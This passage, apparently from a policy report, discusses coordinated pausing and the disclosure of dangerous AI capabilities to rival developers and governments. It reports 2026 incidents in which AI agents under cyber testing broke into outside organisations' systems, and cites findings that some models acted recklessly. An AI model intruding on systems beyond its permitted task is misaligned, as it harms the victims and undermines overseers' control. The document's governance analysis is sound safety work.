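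| Release with added safeguards | Misuse through the product, while the safeguards hold | Theft of the weights, since a thief can run the model without the filters, and harm inside the company |
| Continue training under tighter security | Theft, and escape from the training environment | Further growth of the capability |
| Pause all training and deployment | Further growth of the capability, and misuse by the public | Theft or internal misuse of the model that already exists |

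Anthropic has used several of these measures in turn. It revealed its Mythos model in April 2026 but kept models of that class from the public, partly because they were good at getting past cyber defences, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported. On 9 June it released a version called Claude Fable 5, whose guardrails block high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, according to The Next Web. Such safeguards also affect people with no bad intentions. Within two days of the release, Anthropic was changing course after criticism that it had quietly downgraded some requests.

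A developer can give people who defend computer systems a head start by releasing a model only to selected users, but those users must then help contain it. Anthropic's partners use Mythos 5, a later model, without its cyber safeguards, so the company depends on their security as well as its own. The incidents Anthropic disclosed in July happened in an outside evaluator's environment.

Delaying a model's release does not prevent harm that the model might cause on its own during training. The risk is greatest in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, often while running code and using tools. OpenAI paused this kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and on 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold. Anthropic paused only its higher-risk training environments, for several weeks, and had resumed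 most of the work by 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). These pauses were much narrower than the one Alaga and Schuett propose, but they stopped the activity that seemed most likely to cause another break-in.

OpenAI said that its new security had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The delay to research was probably a larger loss for a company of OpenAI's size.

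The August pauses are only partial evidence of how a company responds to a failed evaluation, because Anthropic was responding to incidents and OpenAI was responding to the breach as well as its preliminary result on Astra. Each company also chose the length and scope of its own pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the changes a good first step but asked for something more predictable and verifiable than "ad hoc decisions to slow down", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

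A model that speeds up AI research needs a different response, because its developer can use it for that purpose without releasing it. Only limits on internal use or on further training address the problem directly. Anthropic's announcement of 30 November included such a limit. Constantin reports that the company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. It will use the delay of at least six weeks to improve alignment and the protection of the weights. Separately, it paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Some news reports treated the two steps as a single delay. Neither step means that Anthropic supports a general halt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds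 that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic once had a firmer commitment. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's summary, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

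Anthropic kept the promise in its policy through several revisions but loosened the terms around it. In October 2024 it replaced detailed lists of safeguards with more general standards, and in March 2025 it dropped a separate promise to define the tests for each level by the time it was developing models at the level below. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

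Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in effect from 24 February, removed the earlier policy's commitment to stop if the required safeguards fell short. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if others don't. The two can differ greatly. For a model that could help make new kinds of biological weapon, Anthropic recommends security roughly at the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 ones to a wider range of uses.

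Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, from April, made explicit that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. Version 3.4, from July, was still the latest listed when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument against an unconditional pause, but a weaker one for the policy that replaced it, because a company could instead promise to stop if named rivals stopped too. Anthropic made roughly this kind of offer in June 2026, but separately from the policy.

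Critics can answer that a promise to pause is useful mainly when competition makes it hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew this one before that happened. The company wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies for the race that they now give as their reason. *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, a secondary account from Atlas Daily, reports that he told Axios the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

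GovAI notes that frameworks like the old policy became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. It was more honest of Anthropic to change the promise openly than to keep it on paper and break it in a crisis. The company has also slowed down several times since February without being obliged to. But the critics are right that a rival deciding whether to pause needs to know in advance what Anthropic will do, and it can't learn that from voluntary pauses.

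### The appendix on competitors

An appendix to the Anthropic policy contains what remains of the commitment. It covers three situations, two of which concern "highly capable" models, defined as those that cross the company's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Evidence needed | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and no competitor will soon have one. | Clear evidence about competitors | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead. |
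| All competitors that have a highly capable frontier model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained. | Strong evidence | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it does. |
| A competitor has a safeguard that reduces the main risks significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost or effort. | Strong evidence | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay. |

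The promise to delay therefore applies when Anthropic is well ahead and would lose little by stopping, or when every relevant rival is already careful. One careless rival close behind is enough to release Anthropic from the promise, even if all the others are careful, and this is the situation coordinated pausing is meant for.

Neither promise to delay applies if Anthropic can't tell how close its rivals are or how good their safeguards are, and the company admits that it often won't have enough information to know. Even an alarming finding about a model's biology or cyber capabilities doesn't trigger either promise unless the model also crosses the AI research threshold.

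Constantin reports that by late November 2026 Anthropic had said it met that threshold, so whether the first situation applied depended on Anthropic having a clear lead. Amodei's remark that the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" suggests that it did not. He also describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, so it looks as if the appendix did not require the six-week delay.

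### What other developers promise about rivals

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company may adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

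The last condition prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards all the way to its rival's level, but it still allows a large reduction. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99% of harmful requests and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 50%. OpenAI could weaken its filters to stop only 60% and still be more protective than the rival. It would also have to show that the change added little overall risk, but this would be easier to argue because attackers could already use the rival's model. How far the safeguards fell would depend largely on how strictly OpenAI judged its own case.

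Google DeepMind and Anthropic may also weigh rivals' models when they judge their own risk. Under its own rules, if Anthropic judges industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on rivals' conduct to justify going ahead, its risk report must compare its models and safeguards with those of its rivals. The report must also explain how the comparison affected the decision, what benefits the company sees in continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation.

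Members of a pausing scheme would have to limit these allowances. Otherwise, one release by a developer outside the scheme could give every member a reason to resume.

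## Telling other developers, and what they do in response

The developer that discovers a dangerous capability also has to warn its rivals. Alaga and Schuett describe three ways to do this. The developer can contact the other companies directly, for example by email. It can publish the finding. Or it can tell a third party, such as an auditor, an industry body or a regulator, which then tells the others.

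### Choosing a route

Direct contact is fastest if the developer already knows whom to write to. On Friday 24 July 2026, Anthropic established that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. It notified the organisations and its outside evaluator the following Monday and went public that Thursday (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The sender can also include more detail in a private message, because it chooses who reads it. But the message doesn't reach companies the sender leaves out, and the recipients are competitors. They learn that the capability is within reach and roughly how far the sender has got, and a careless recipient could use the warning to guide its own research.

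Publication reaches developers that belong to no agreement and would not be notified privately. It also reaches attackers, so the developer has to withhold some details. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, it said they had exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, but it did not name the product until a week later. The post also revealed to competitors that OpenAI had an unreleased model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, its newest public model.

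Publishing also brings scrutiny, which Alaga and Schuett expected to make developers reluctant to publish. Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August, and within days the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent the company a letter questioning its safeguards, its containment of models under test and its ability to detect problems.

Reporting through a third party adds some delay, but the third party can remove the sender's name, combine reports from several companies and decide who needs to know. Alaga and Schuett think this route may also avoid some of the problems with competition law. Because an auditor would need permission to notify other developers, they propose including that right in each audit contract.

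| Route | Speed | Confidentiality | What competitors learn | What attackers learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contact | Hours to days, if contacts exist | High, but depends on every recipient | Who found the capability, and how advanced its model is | Nothing, unless someone leaks |
| Publication | Days, or weeks for a full account | None | The same, minus whatever the developer withholds | That the capability exists, and perhaps where to look for it |
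| Third party | Days, plus the time it takes to assess the report | High, but one body holds everyone's secrets | Possibly only that some developer has found it | Nothing, unless someone leaks or breaks in |

A developer can use all three in turn, starting with private messages and publishing once it has removed the dangerous details. Deciding when to publish is difficult. People who keep a software flaw secret can disclose it once most users have installed the patch, because the flaw is then no longer very useful to attackers. A dangerous capability has no patch, so a developer that starts with private warnings should set a publication date at the outset, or it may never find a good time to publish.

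### What a useful notice contains

A company warned about a rival's model has to work out whether its own models could have the same dangerous capability and how quickly it needs to find out. It can't do either if it is told only that the rival's model is "high risk".

| Include | What the recipient can do with it | Leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The capability: what the model did, and whose skills that replaces | Compare it with its own danger threshold | The harmful product itself, such as a working attack or a laboratory protocol |
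| The test: version, tools and number of attempts | Run the same test | Questions and answers, except through a secure private channel |
| The result, including failed attempts | Compare scores | Transcripts that contain usable steps |
| Confidence: suspected or confirmed, and by whom | Choose between a short hold and a pause | Guesses presented as findings |
| The type of model: general or specialised, stage of training, rough scale | Decide which of its own models to test first | Training methods, release dates and prices |
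| The safeguards tried, and how well they worked | Avoid relying on one that has failed | Working ways around safeguards still in use |

A developer that receives such a notice can do more than run an immediate test. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) gives the example of a developer revising its own safety framework after hearing about new capabilities or risks elsewhere.

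OpenAI published its notice on 21 July, two days after the security alert that led it to discover its models' part in the attack. The notice named the benchmark and one of the models, said the company had reduced the models' tendency to refuse cyber tasks, and outlined what happened. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that many people wanted more information. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at a rival company, asked for a detailed transcript and wanted to know whether the agent in charge had known about the hacking. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, posted 13 points he wanted OpenAI to explore.

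OpenAI could not have answered most of this in two days, and its full technical report took until 26 August. The short notice was still worth sending, because Anthropic began searching its own records two days after reading it. Waiting for a complete account would have delayed other developers by five weeks.

Early notices do contain mistakes, though. On 30 July Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the model had been misinformed about its surroundings and had not behaved badly. On 9 September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what they believed. A rival that read only the July version might have checked its network settings and never examined its models' behaviour. The sender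 should separate what it observed from what it thinks the observation means, and send corrections to everyone who got the original.

Developers can also send too many warnings. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that reports without context or clear relevance make important ones harder to notice. A company that received a warning every week would probably stop convening its senior staff to read them.

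### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Forum runs the only standing channel that developers have built for this purpose. The Forum's members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. When its director testified to Congress in June 2026, the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The agreement covers three kinds of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out:

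- Vulnerabilities, such as "jailbreaks" (wording that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) and ways of corrupting its training data.
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it, including information about who is behind them.
- "Capabilities of concern", which could cause large-scale harm to society. The Forum's examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattacks, and the ability of a model to act on its own.

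Coordinated pausing needs the last of these. A member whose model fails a dangerous capability evaluation can tell five of its main competitors through a private channel that already has legal protections.

Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, including designing evaluations, improving safeguards, planning for incidents and finding weaknesses in their own systems. This partly addresses the worry that a warning will give other developers research ideas, although it would be hard to prove that a company's engineers had learned nothing from one. The list doesn't specifically mention stopping work because of another member's finding. A member could probably justify doing so under incident response or internal safety policy, but a scheme that relied on this channel should explicitly permit it.

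How much members have used the channel for capabilities is less clear. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress report from February 2026, states that firms have shared the information the agreement covers, and gives security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols as examples. Members also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either harmless or harmful ends. In May 2026 the Forum added that the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member firms. Neither account describes a company telling the others that its model had acquired a dangerous capability. This may have happened, but the channel is confidential, so outsiders cannot confirm it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*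 (2025) had already called the details of implementation and use unclear.

The Frontier Model Forum describes the sharing as voluntary. Its published accounts mention no deadline for reporting a finding, no duty to run a particular evaluation and no duty to pause. The Forum also takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, which goes to governments under separate laws. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) asks Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under competition and export-control law, which suggests that members are still unsure what the law allows.

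Several frontier developers are outside the agreement. Elon Musk's AI company (xAI in some accounts, SpaceX in others) and Nvidia signed the White House accord of September 2026 but are not among the Forum's six members. Mistral, the French developer, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, are not members either. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but mentions no promise to notify one another.

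The Forum said in February that it planned to try sharing with other frontier companies, and in May that it was still working on this. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a standards organisation by early 2027, which may take over some of this work.

### How four developers responded to the same kind of failure

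Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had entered outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. These incidents are the best available evidence of how rivals respond to one another's bad news, although they were not failed evaluations.

| Developer | Earliest known incident | Disclosure | What led to it |
|---|---|---|---|
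| OpenAI | July 2026 | 21 July | A security alert on 19 July, which the company linked the next day to an attack that Hugging Face had reported |
| Anthropic | January 2026 | 30 July (three incidents), 9 September (a fourth) | A search of its records after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Meta | Not public | 5 August | Not established |
| Google | May 2026 | Mid-September | A *Wall Street Journal* report |

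The companies disclosed the incidents in almost the reverse of the order in which they happened. OpenAI's break-in was among the last but became public first, partly because the victim, Hugging Face, noticed it and reported on 16 July that an unknown AI agent had attacked it. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected anything. Without OpenAI's post, Anthropic might not have found its own incidents for months.

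On 23 July, Anthropic began searching 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It says OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search. It found the first suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents, and it then urged other labs to do the same. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all belong to the Forum, but Anthropic attributes its search to a public blog post and mentions no private warning.

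Meta disclosed its incident six days after Anthropic disclosed its own, so Meta may have been following Anthropic's advice, but it has not said so. Both incidents happened because Irregular, a security company that runs cyber evaluations for several developers, had left a test environment connected to the internet. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) reports that Irregular described Meta's incident as the same problem Anthropic had found.

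Google's incidents also occurred in tests run by Irregular. Kerns (2026) recounts in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Google confirmed them only after the newspaper report. TechSpot, in the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), accuses Google of keeping quiet for months, which may be a little unfair, depending on when Google knew. Anthropic wrote that neither it nor Irregular had been aware of the fault before late July. Unless Google found its incidents independently, it could have kept them quiet for only about seven weeks, rather than since May.

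Seven weeks is still a long time, and a third party could help shorten such delays. By 27 July, Irregular knew of a fault that could affect any client using the same environment. A clause of the kind Alaga and Schuett propose would have let it warn all those clients that day. It may well have done so privately. The public record doesn't establish when Meta and Google heard about the fault.

Sharing an evaluator also spreads mistakes, since one faulty set-up exposed the models of at least three developers. But a shared evaluator can also fix a mistake for all of its clients at once. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tests.

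A rival that reports finding nothing after a two-day search of its records gives only weak reassurance, because a first search can miss serious incidents. Anthropic's first search, which used AI agents, missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator reviewing the incidents, and found the fourth break-in. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, just under 2%, which Claude then examined more closely, finding nothing else as serious.

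These cases are encouraging evidence that warnings are useful, but much weaker evidence that they lead other developers to pause. Reviewing old transcripts takes a company little effort, and Anthropic stopped its own evaluations only when it saw signs of trouble in them. OpenAI's August announcement that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cyber was closer to the kind of notice Alaga and Schuett describe. Anthropic did pause some training that month, but gave its own incidents as the reason.

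### Which models count as similar

Alaga and Schuett ask notified developers to pause the same four activities as the discovering developer if their own models are similar to that developer's model. They suggest that similarity could be judged by architecture, size, training data and computing power, but set no cut-offs. A company can't apply any of these criteria without details of its rival's model, which are usually trade secrets.

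Architecture is the weakest basis for deciding which models are covered. Nearly all leading language models are variants of the transformer, so a loose definition would cover almost every frontier model. A company could avoid a strict definition by changing a detail unrelated to the danger.

Size is a better guide to general ability, but a rough one. The research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller role, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The difference may reflect how the models were inclined to behave as much as what they could do, but size would not have revealed it either way. Developers can also give small models the abilities of large ones through distillation, which means training them on a stronger model's outputs, so a rule that covers only large models would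 miss these small models.

Training data can matter a great deal in biology, since a model that has seen no virology papers probably knows less virology. It matters less for cyberattacks, which rely on programming skills that every developer wants its models to have. Developers also rarely know exactly what is in their own data, let alone a competitor's.

Computing power is the easiest to measure, and a rule based on it would work for a while, but better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed. Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with 90 units of computing power, and the scheme treats a model as similar if it was trained with at least half as much. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate in Anthropic's example of a year's progress, another developer could reach the same capability with less than the 45-unit minimum after about eight months, and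 with 30 units after a year. The measure also leaves out computing power that a model uses after training. OpenAI found that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning.

A simpler rule is to have each notified developer run the same evaluation on its own models and pause the ones that fail. The evaluation measures the dangerous capability directly, and the developer that discovered it doesn't have to explain how it built its model.

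Anthropic has tried something close to this. It built tests that recreate parts of its own incidents and of those other companies had disclosed, including a scenario based on the Hugging Face attack. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. That gap would have been hard to predict from the models' size or architecture. The tests measured what the models tend to do, whereas dangerous capability evaluations measure what models can do, and Anthropic was unsure how much to read into the results. It also had to work from public descriptions of the other companies' incidents, so it couldn't know how closely its tests matched the originals, a problem that a notice with the actual test attached would have solved.

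Suppose a notice leads several companies to identify 20 models that might be similar, of which five have the dangerous capability. Pausing all 20 would stop 15 safe models. If the companies first run a test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and pause only the models that fail, they stop on average 4.5 dangerous models and 0.75 safe ones. On average, they miss one dangerous model every two times they do this. If they add a second, independent test with the same error rates and pause any model that fails either, they stop on average 4.95 dangerous models and about 1.5 safe ones. The second test seems well worth adding, because it almost eliminates the misses and stops, on average, less than one additional safe model.

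The rule has some gaps that more testing won't close. A company that doesn't want to pause can test half-heartedly, which is a reason to have someone else run the test. Testing takes weeks, so companies would need to hold back any release of the models in question until the results are in. Developers also can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so for a planned training run they have to judge from something like computing power whether the capability is likely to appear, then test partly trained versions along the way.

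Similarity is therefore most useful for deciding which models to test. The definition can be rough and broad at that stage, because including a safe model by mistake leads to one unnecessary evaluation rather than several months of lost work.

### Models whose weights are already public

Some of the models that fail will be beyond anyone's control because their developers have already published the weights. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can tighten the filters, block a user or switch the model off. Once the weights are public, anyone who has downloaded them can run the model, remove the filters, train it further and pass it on under another name. The developer can delete its download page and ask hosting sites to remove other copies, which slows new downloads but doesn't affect the copies people already have.

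Alaga and Schuett's proposed ban on publishing frontier weights would not bind developers outside the scheme, and it would not fully protect those inside it. Meserole told Congress that distillation transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards, and that attackers can freely use the resulting models once someone releases them openly. A model with public weights can therefore gain a dangerous capability from a well-guarded commercial model even if nobody steals that model's weights. This is a reason to restrict access to a dangerous model early, because the longer it answers questions, the more answers others can collect for distillation.

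OpenAI wrote in August that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon match the capabilities behind the Hugging Face attack. If so, a pause among the leading companies gives them limited time, and they should plan from the start for when it runs out.

One advantage of open weights is that anyone can test them. A third party that received a notice could run the evaluation on all the leading open-weight models within days, including those from developers that haven't joined any scheme. The results would help other developers decide what to pause. If an open-weight model already has the capability, withholding another developer's well-filtered product prevents less harm, though there may still be good reason not to train anything stronger.

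Extending the restriction much below the frontier would be a mistake. Alaga and Schuett stress that publishing the weights of less advanced models is often valuable. Defenders use these models too. Hugging Face was already using open-source models to contain and reconstruct the July attack when OpenAI's staff contacted it.

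## Telling governments and the people who must defend against the capability

Rival developers that receive a warning can test and pause their own models, but they can't repair the software that runs a power station or refuse a suspicious order for synthetic DNA. That work falls to government agencies, software maintainers and companies that may never have dealt with an AI developer. They need to hear about a dangerous capability before attackers have it.

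### The clearinghouse proposal

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, then designed a system for such warnings in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. The capabilities it covers are largely the dangerous ones that developers already test for. They are called "dual-use" because defenders can use some of them too.

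The process starts with a finder, who is usually the developer's own evaluation team but could be a contractor such as METR, a government tester, or an independent researcher who gets a public model to do something alarming. The finder fills in a standard form and sends it to a clearinghouse, which assesses reports of dangerous capabilities and passes them to those who need to act. O'Brien and colleagues propose putting the clearinghouse inside the US government and having Congress require reports from the developers of the most advanced models. They want a deadline for reporting but don't choose one. The US cyber incident rules they cite as precedents set deadlines ranging from one hour to 72 hours.

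Clearinghouse staff check what kind of danger the report describes and how urgent it is. O'Brien and colleagues would adapt the method that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, uses to sort software flaws by what someone should do about them, under labels such as "track", "attend" and "act". The labels would need agreed meanings, because one official might use "high" for a capability he expects to cause ten deaths and another might reserve it for a thousand.

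The report then goes to a lead agency, which runs a standing working group of other agencies, companies and outside experts. CISA would lead on cyberattacks, and the Department of Energy's nuclear security arm might lead on nuclear weapons. No existing agency is responsible for models that can copy themselves from server to server, so the clearinghouse would handle that danger until it found an organization better suited to it. If hundreds or thousands of lives were at stake, the President and the National Security Council would take over.

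| Who gets the report | What they can do with it |
|---|---|
| Government agencies | Order tests of similar models, find out which infrastructure is exposed, warn allies, tighten export controls |
| The discovering developer | Restrict access, secure the weights, pause work, lend the model and its experts to defenders |
| Other AI developers | Check their own models |
| Companies that rent out computing power | Refuse to host the model, or shut down a system that is spreading |
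| Companies in the threatened sector | Patch software, or screen orders for dangerous DNA |

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the plan with a scenario in which a model proves able, partway through training, to break into critical infrastructure. The developer reports this and tightens security. CISA repeats the evaluation, finds the result alarming and tells the National Security Council. Agencies then use the model itself to find flaws in infrastructure so that operators can fix them. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks, but achieves very little.

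A year is a generous estimate of how long defenders would have. Amodei says the leading American companies are no more than a few months apart. A hostile state may be further behind, but it could steal the weights. Many infrastructure operators take longer than a few months to replace old equipment.

A clearinghouse would be cheap. Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024), in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, estimate that it would need 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. They expect most early reports to come from five to ten companies. If ten companies tested every quarter in each of the six areas of danger that O'Brien and colleagues list, and reported every result, they would send 240 reports a year, well within that range. Members of the public could send far more, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving known evaluators an electronic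 signature that moves their reports to the front of the queue.

The content of the reports may be a bigger problem than their number. In 2024, Kraprayoon and colleagues saw no immediate concern that existing models could meaningfully help malicious actors, so they designed a "fire alarm" for sudden jumps in capability. A year later, leading developers could no longer rule out that their models gave such help in biology. If a clearinghouse opened now, developers would send it much the same statement about almost every new frontier model, and agencies would learn little. Several of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues consulted anticipated this and argued for continuous monitoring, since small gains add up. A useful report would need to describe what the new model can do that the last one couldn't.

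People who find dangerous capabilities also have reasons not to report them. A company may fear that an agency will leak its trade secrets. A tester whose model works out classified facts about nuclear weapons might break secrecy laws just by receiving the answer, and proving that a model can design a banned drug might require making it. O'Brien and colleagues want Congress to legally protect people who report such findings. Without that protection, a cautious company lawyer would probably advise against running the test.

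### Where the comparison with software flaws fails

The plan takes its order of events from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the usual way of handling flaws in software. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, the maker prepares a patch, and the finder publishes the details once users have had a chance to install it. If the flaw affects many products, or the maker doesn't answer, a coordinator steps in. O'Brien and colleagues also draw on this practice when they propose that each company have a public address where outside researchers can send reports, and staff who read them.

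One guide to vulnerability disclosure describes the process as asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is "no one". Disclosure of a software flaw eventually reaches that point, but disclosure of a dangerous capability may not, because each new developer that approaches the capability must be told, along with the people who must defend against its model.

The people who must fix the problem are also different. A software maker can repair its own product and protect everyone who installs the patch from that flaw. An AI developer can add filters to its own model, but they won't protect a hospital from a rival's model that could break into its computers next year. Thousands of hospitals, banks and utilities have to fix their own systems, though none of them caused the problem.

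Secrecy therefore helps only to the extent that defenders use the time it gives them. According to O'Brien and colleagues, while defenders work, attackers must either not know that the capability is available or be unable to get a model that has it. A leak can reveal the capability, and theft or an early release of the weights can give attackers the model. Even if nobody leaks or steals anything, other developers will reach the capability by themselves, and a clearinghouse can't stop them.

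In one respect, defenders gain more from early access to an AI model than from early notice of a software flaw. Knowing about a single flaw helps them fix only that flaw, whereas a model that can find unknown flaws for an attacker can also find them for the people who maintain the software. Defenders who get the model first can use it to help repair their software.

### What the law requires developers to report

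President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to give the US Commerce Department the results of certain evaluations of their most powerful models. O'Brien and colleagues planned to build on the order, but they doubted that its legal basis would hold and wanted Congress to pass something stronger. Courts never had to rule on that question, because the Trump administration revoked the order on its first day in office (Lewis Brisbois, *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, 2026).

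California, New York and the European Union have passed laws with reporting duties. The table covers California's SB 53 as enacted in September 2025 and New York's RAISE Act as the governor signed it that December, with the amendments she had agreed with the legislature. The European row combines the AI Act with its Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act.

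| Law | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury after someone steals or alters the weights, or after loss of control; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
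| New York, RAISE Act (due in January 2027) | Safety incidents, on terms close to California's | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Death; serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Under the Act, without undue delay. Under the Code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cyber breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

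Suppose a developer finds, before release, that its model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Nobody has used the model to do so, and the weights are secure. In California this is not a reportable incident, because no one has come to harm and the model hasn't deceived its developer. The same is probably true in New York. The finding isn't a "serious incident" in Europe either, since that term requires something to have gone wrong in the world. The shortest reporting deadlines in all three laws start when, in this report's terms, a capability has become an incident.

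The finding could still reach a regulator by slower routes. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model. These summaries would probably cover a model that might sabotage its developer's work, but might well leave out a biology result that becomes dangerous only when outsiders can use the model. The law also protects employees responsible for safety work if they report a substantial danger to the authorities, so a worried evaluator can lawfully send a warning even if the company doesn't have to.

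Europe comes closest to requiring a report of the capability. A developer that follows the Code gives the AI Office a report on each new model by the time the model goes on the European market, covering the evaluations and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The finding about the pathogen belongs in that report. But a developer that shelves the model because of the finding doesn't have to file one, so the AI Office may never hear of the most alarming results. The Act also requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks when a model passes a set amount of training computation, but they needn't say what the model can do. Meta declined to sign the Code, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act.

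Legislators could close the gap by requiring developers to report a dangerous capability when they first suspect it, rather than when they confirm it. With Astra, 25 days passed between OpenAI's first suspicion on 7 August 2026 and its confirmation. If the clock had started with the suspicion, New York's 72 hours would have run out on 10 August, the Code's five days for cyber breaches on 12 August and California's 15 days on 22 August. Defenders would have lost most of a month if the duty had waited for confirmation. The first report should therefore be short and provisional, with a fuller one to follow. The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that incident reports will be unreliable if the deadline assumes that the company has already found the cause.

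The Forum would rather let companies share early warning signs voluntarily. Besides the risk that too many reports bury the important ones, it points out that companies will share less if joining a voluntary channel can expose them to a legal obligation. Both concerns are reasonable. They count against a duty to report every worrying test score, but much less against a duty to report that a model has crossed a threshold the company set itself and has already promised to act on. Such crossings should happen a few times a year at most.

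### Testing agreements and the American order of June 2026

Governments can also learn about a capability by testing for it themselves. Companies at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, test frontier models before release. The US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major models before and after release.

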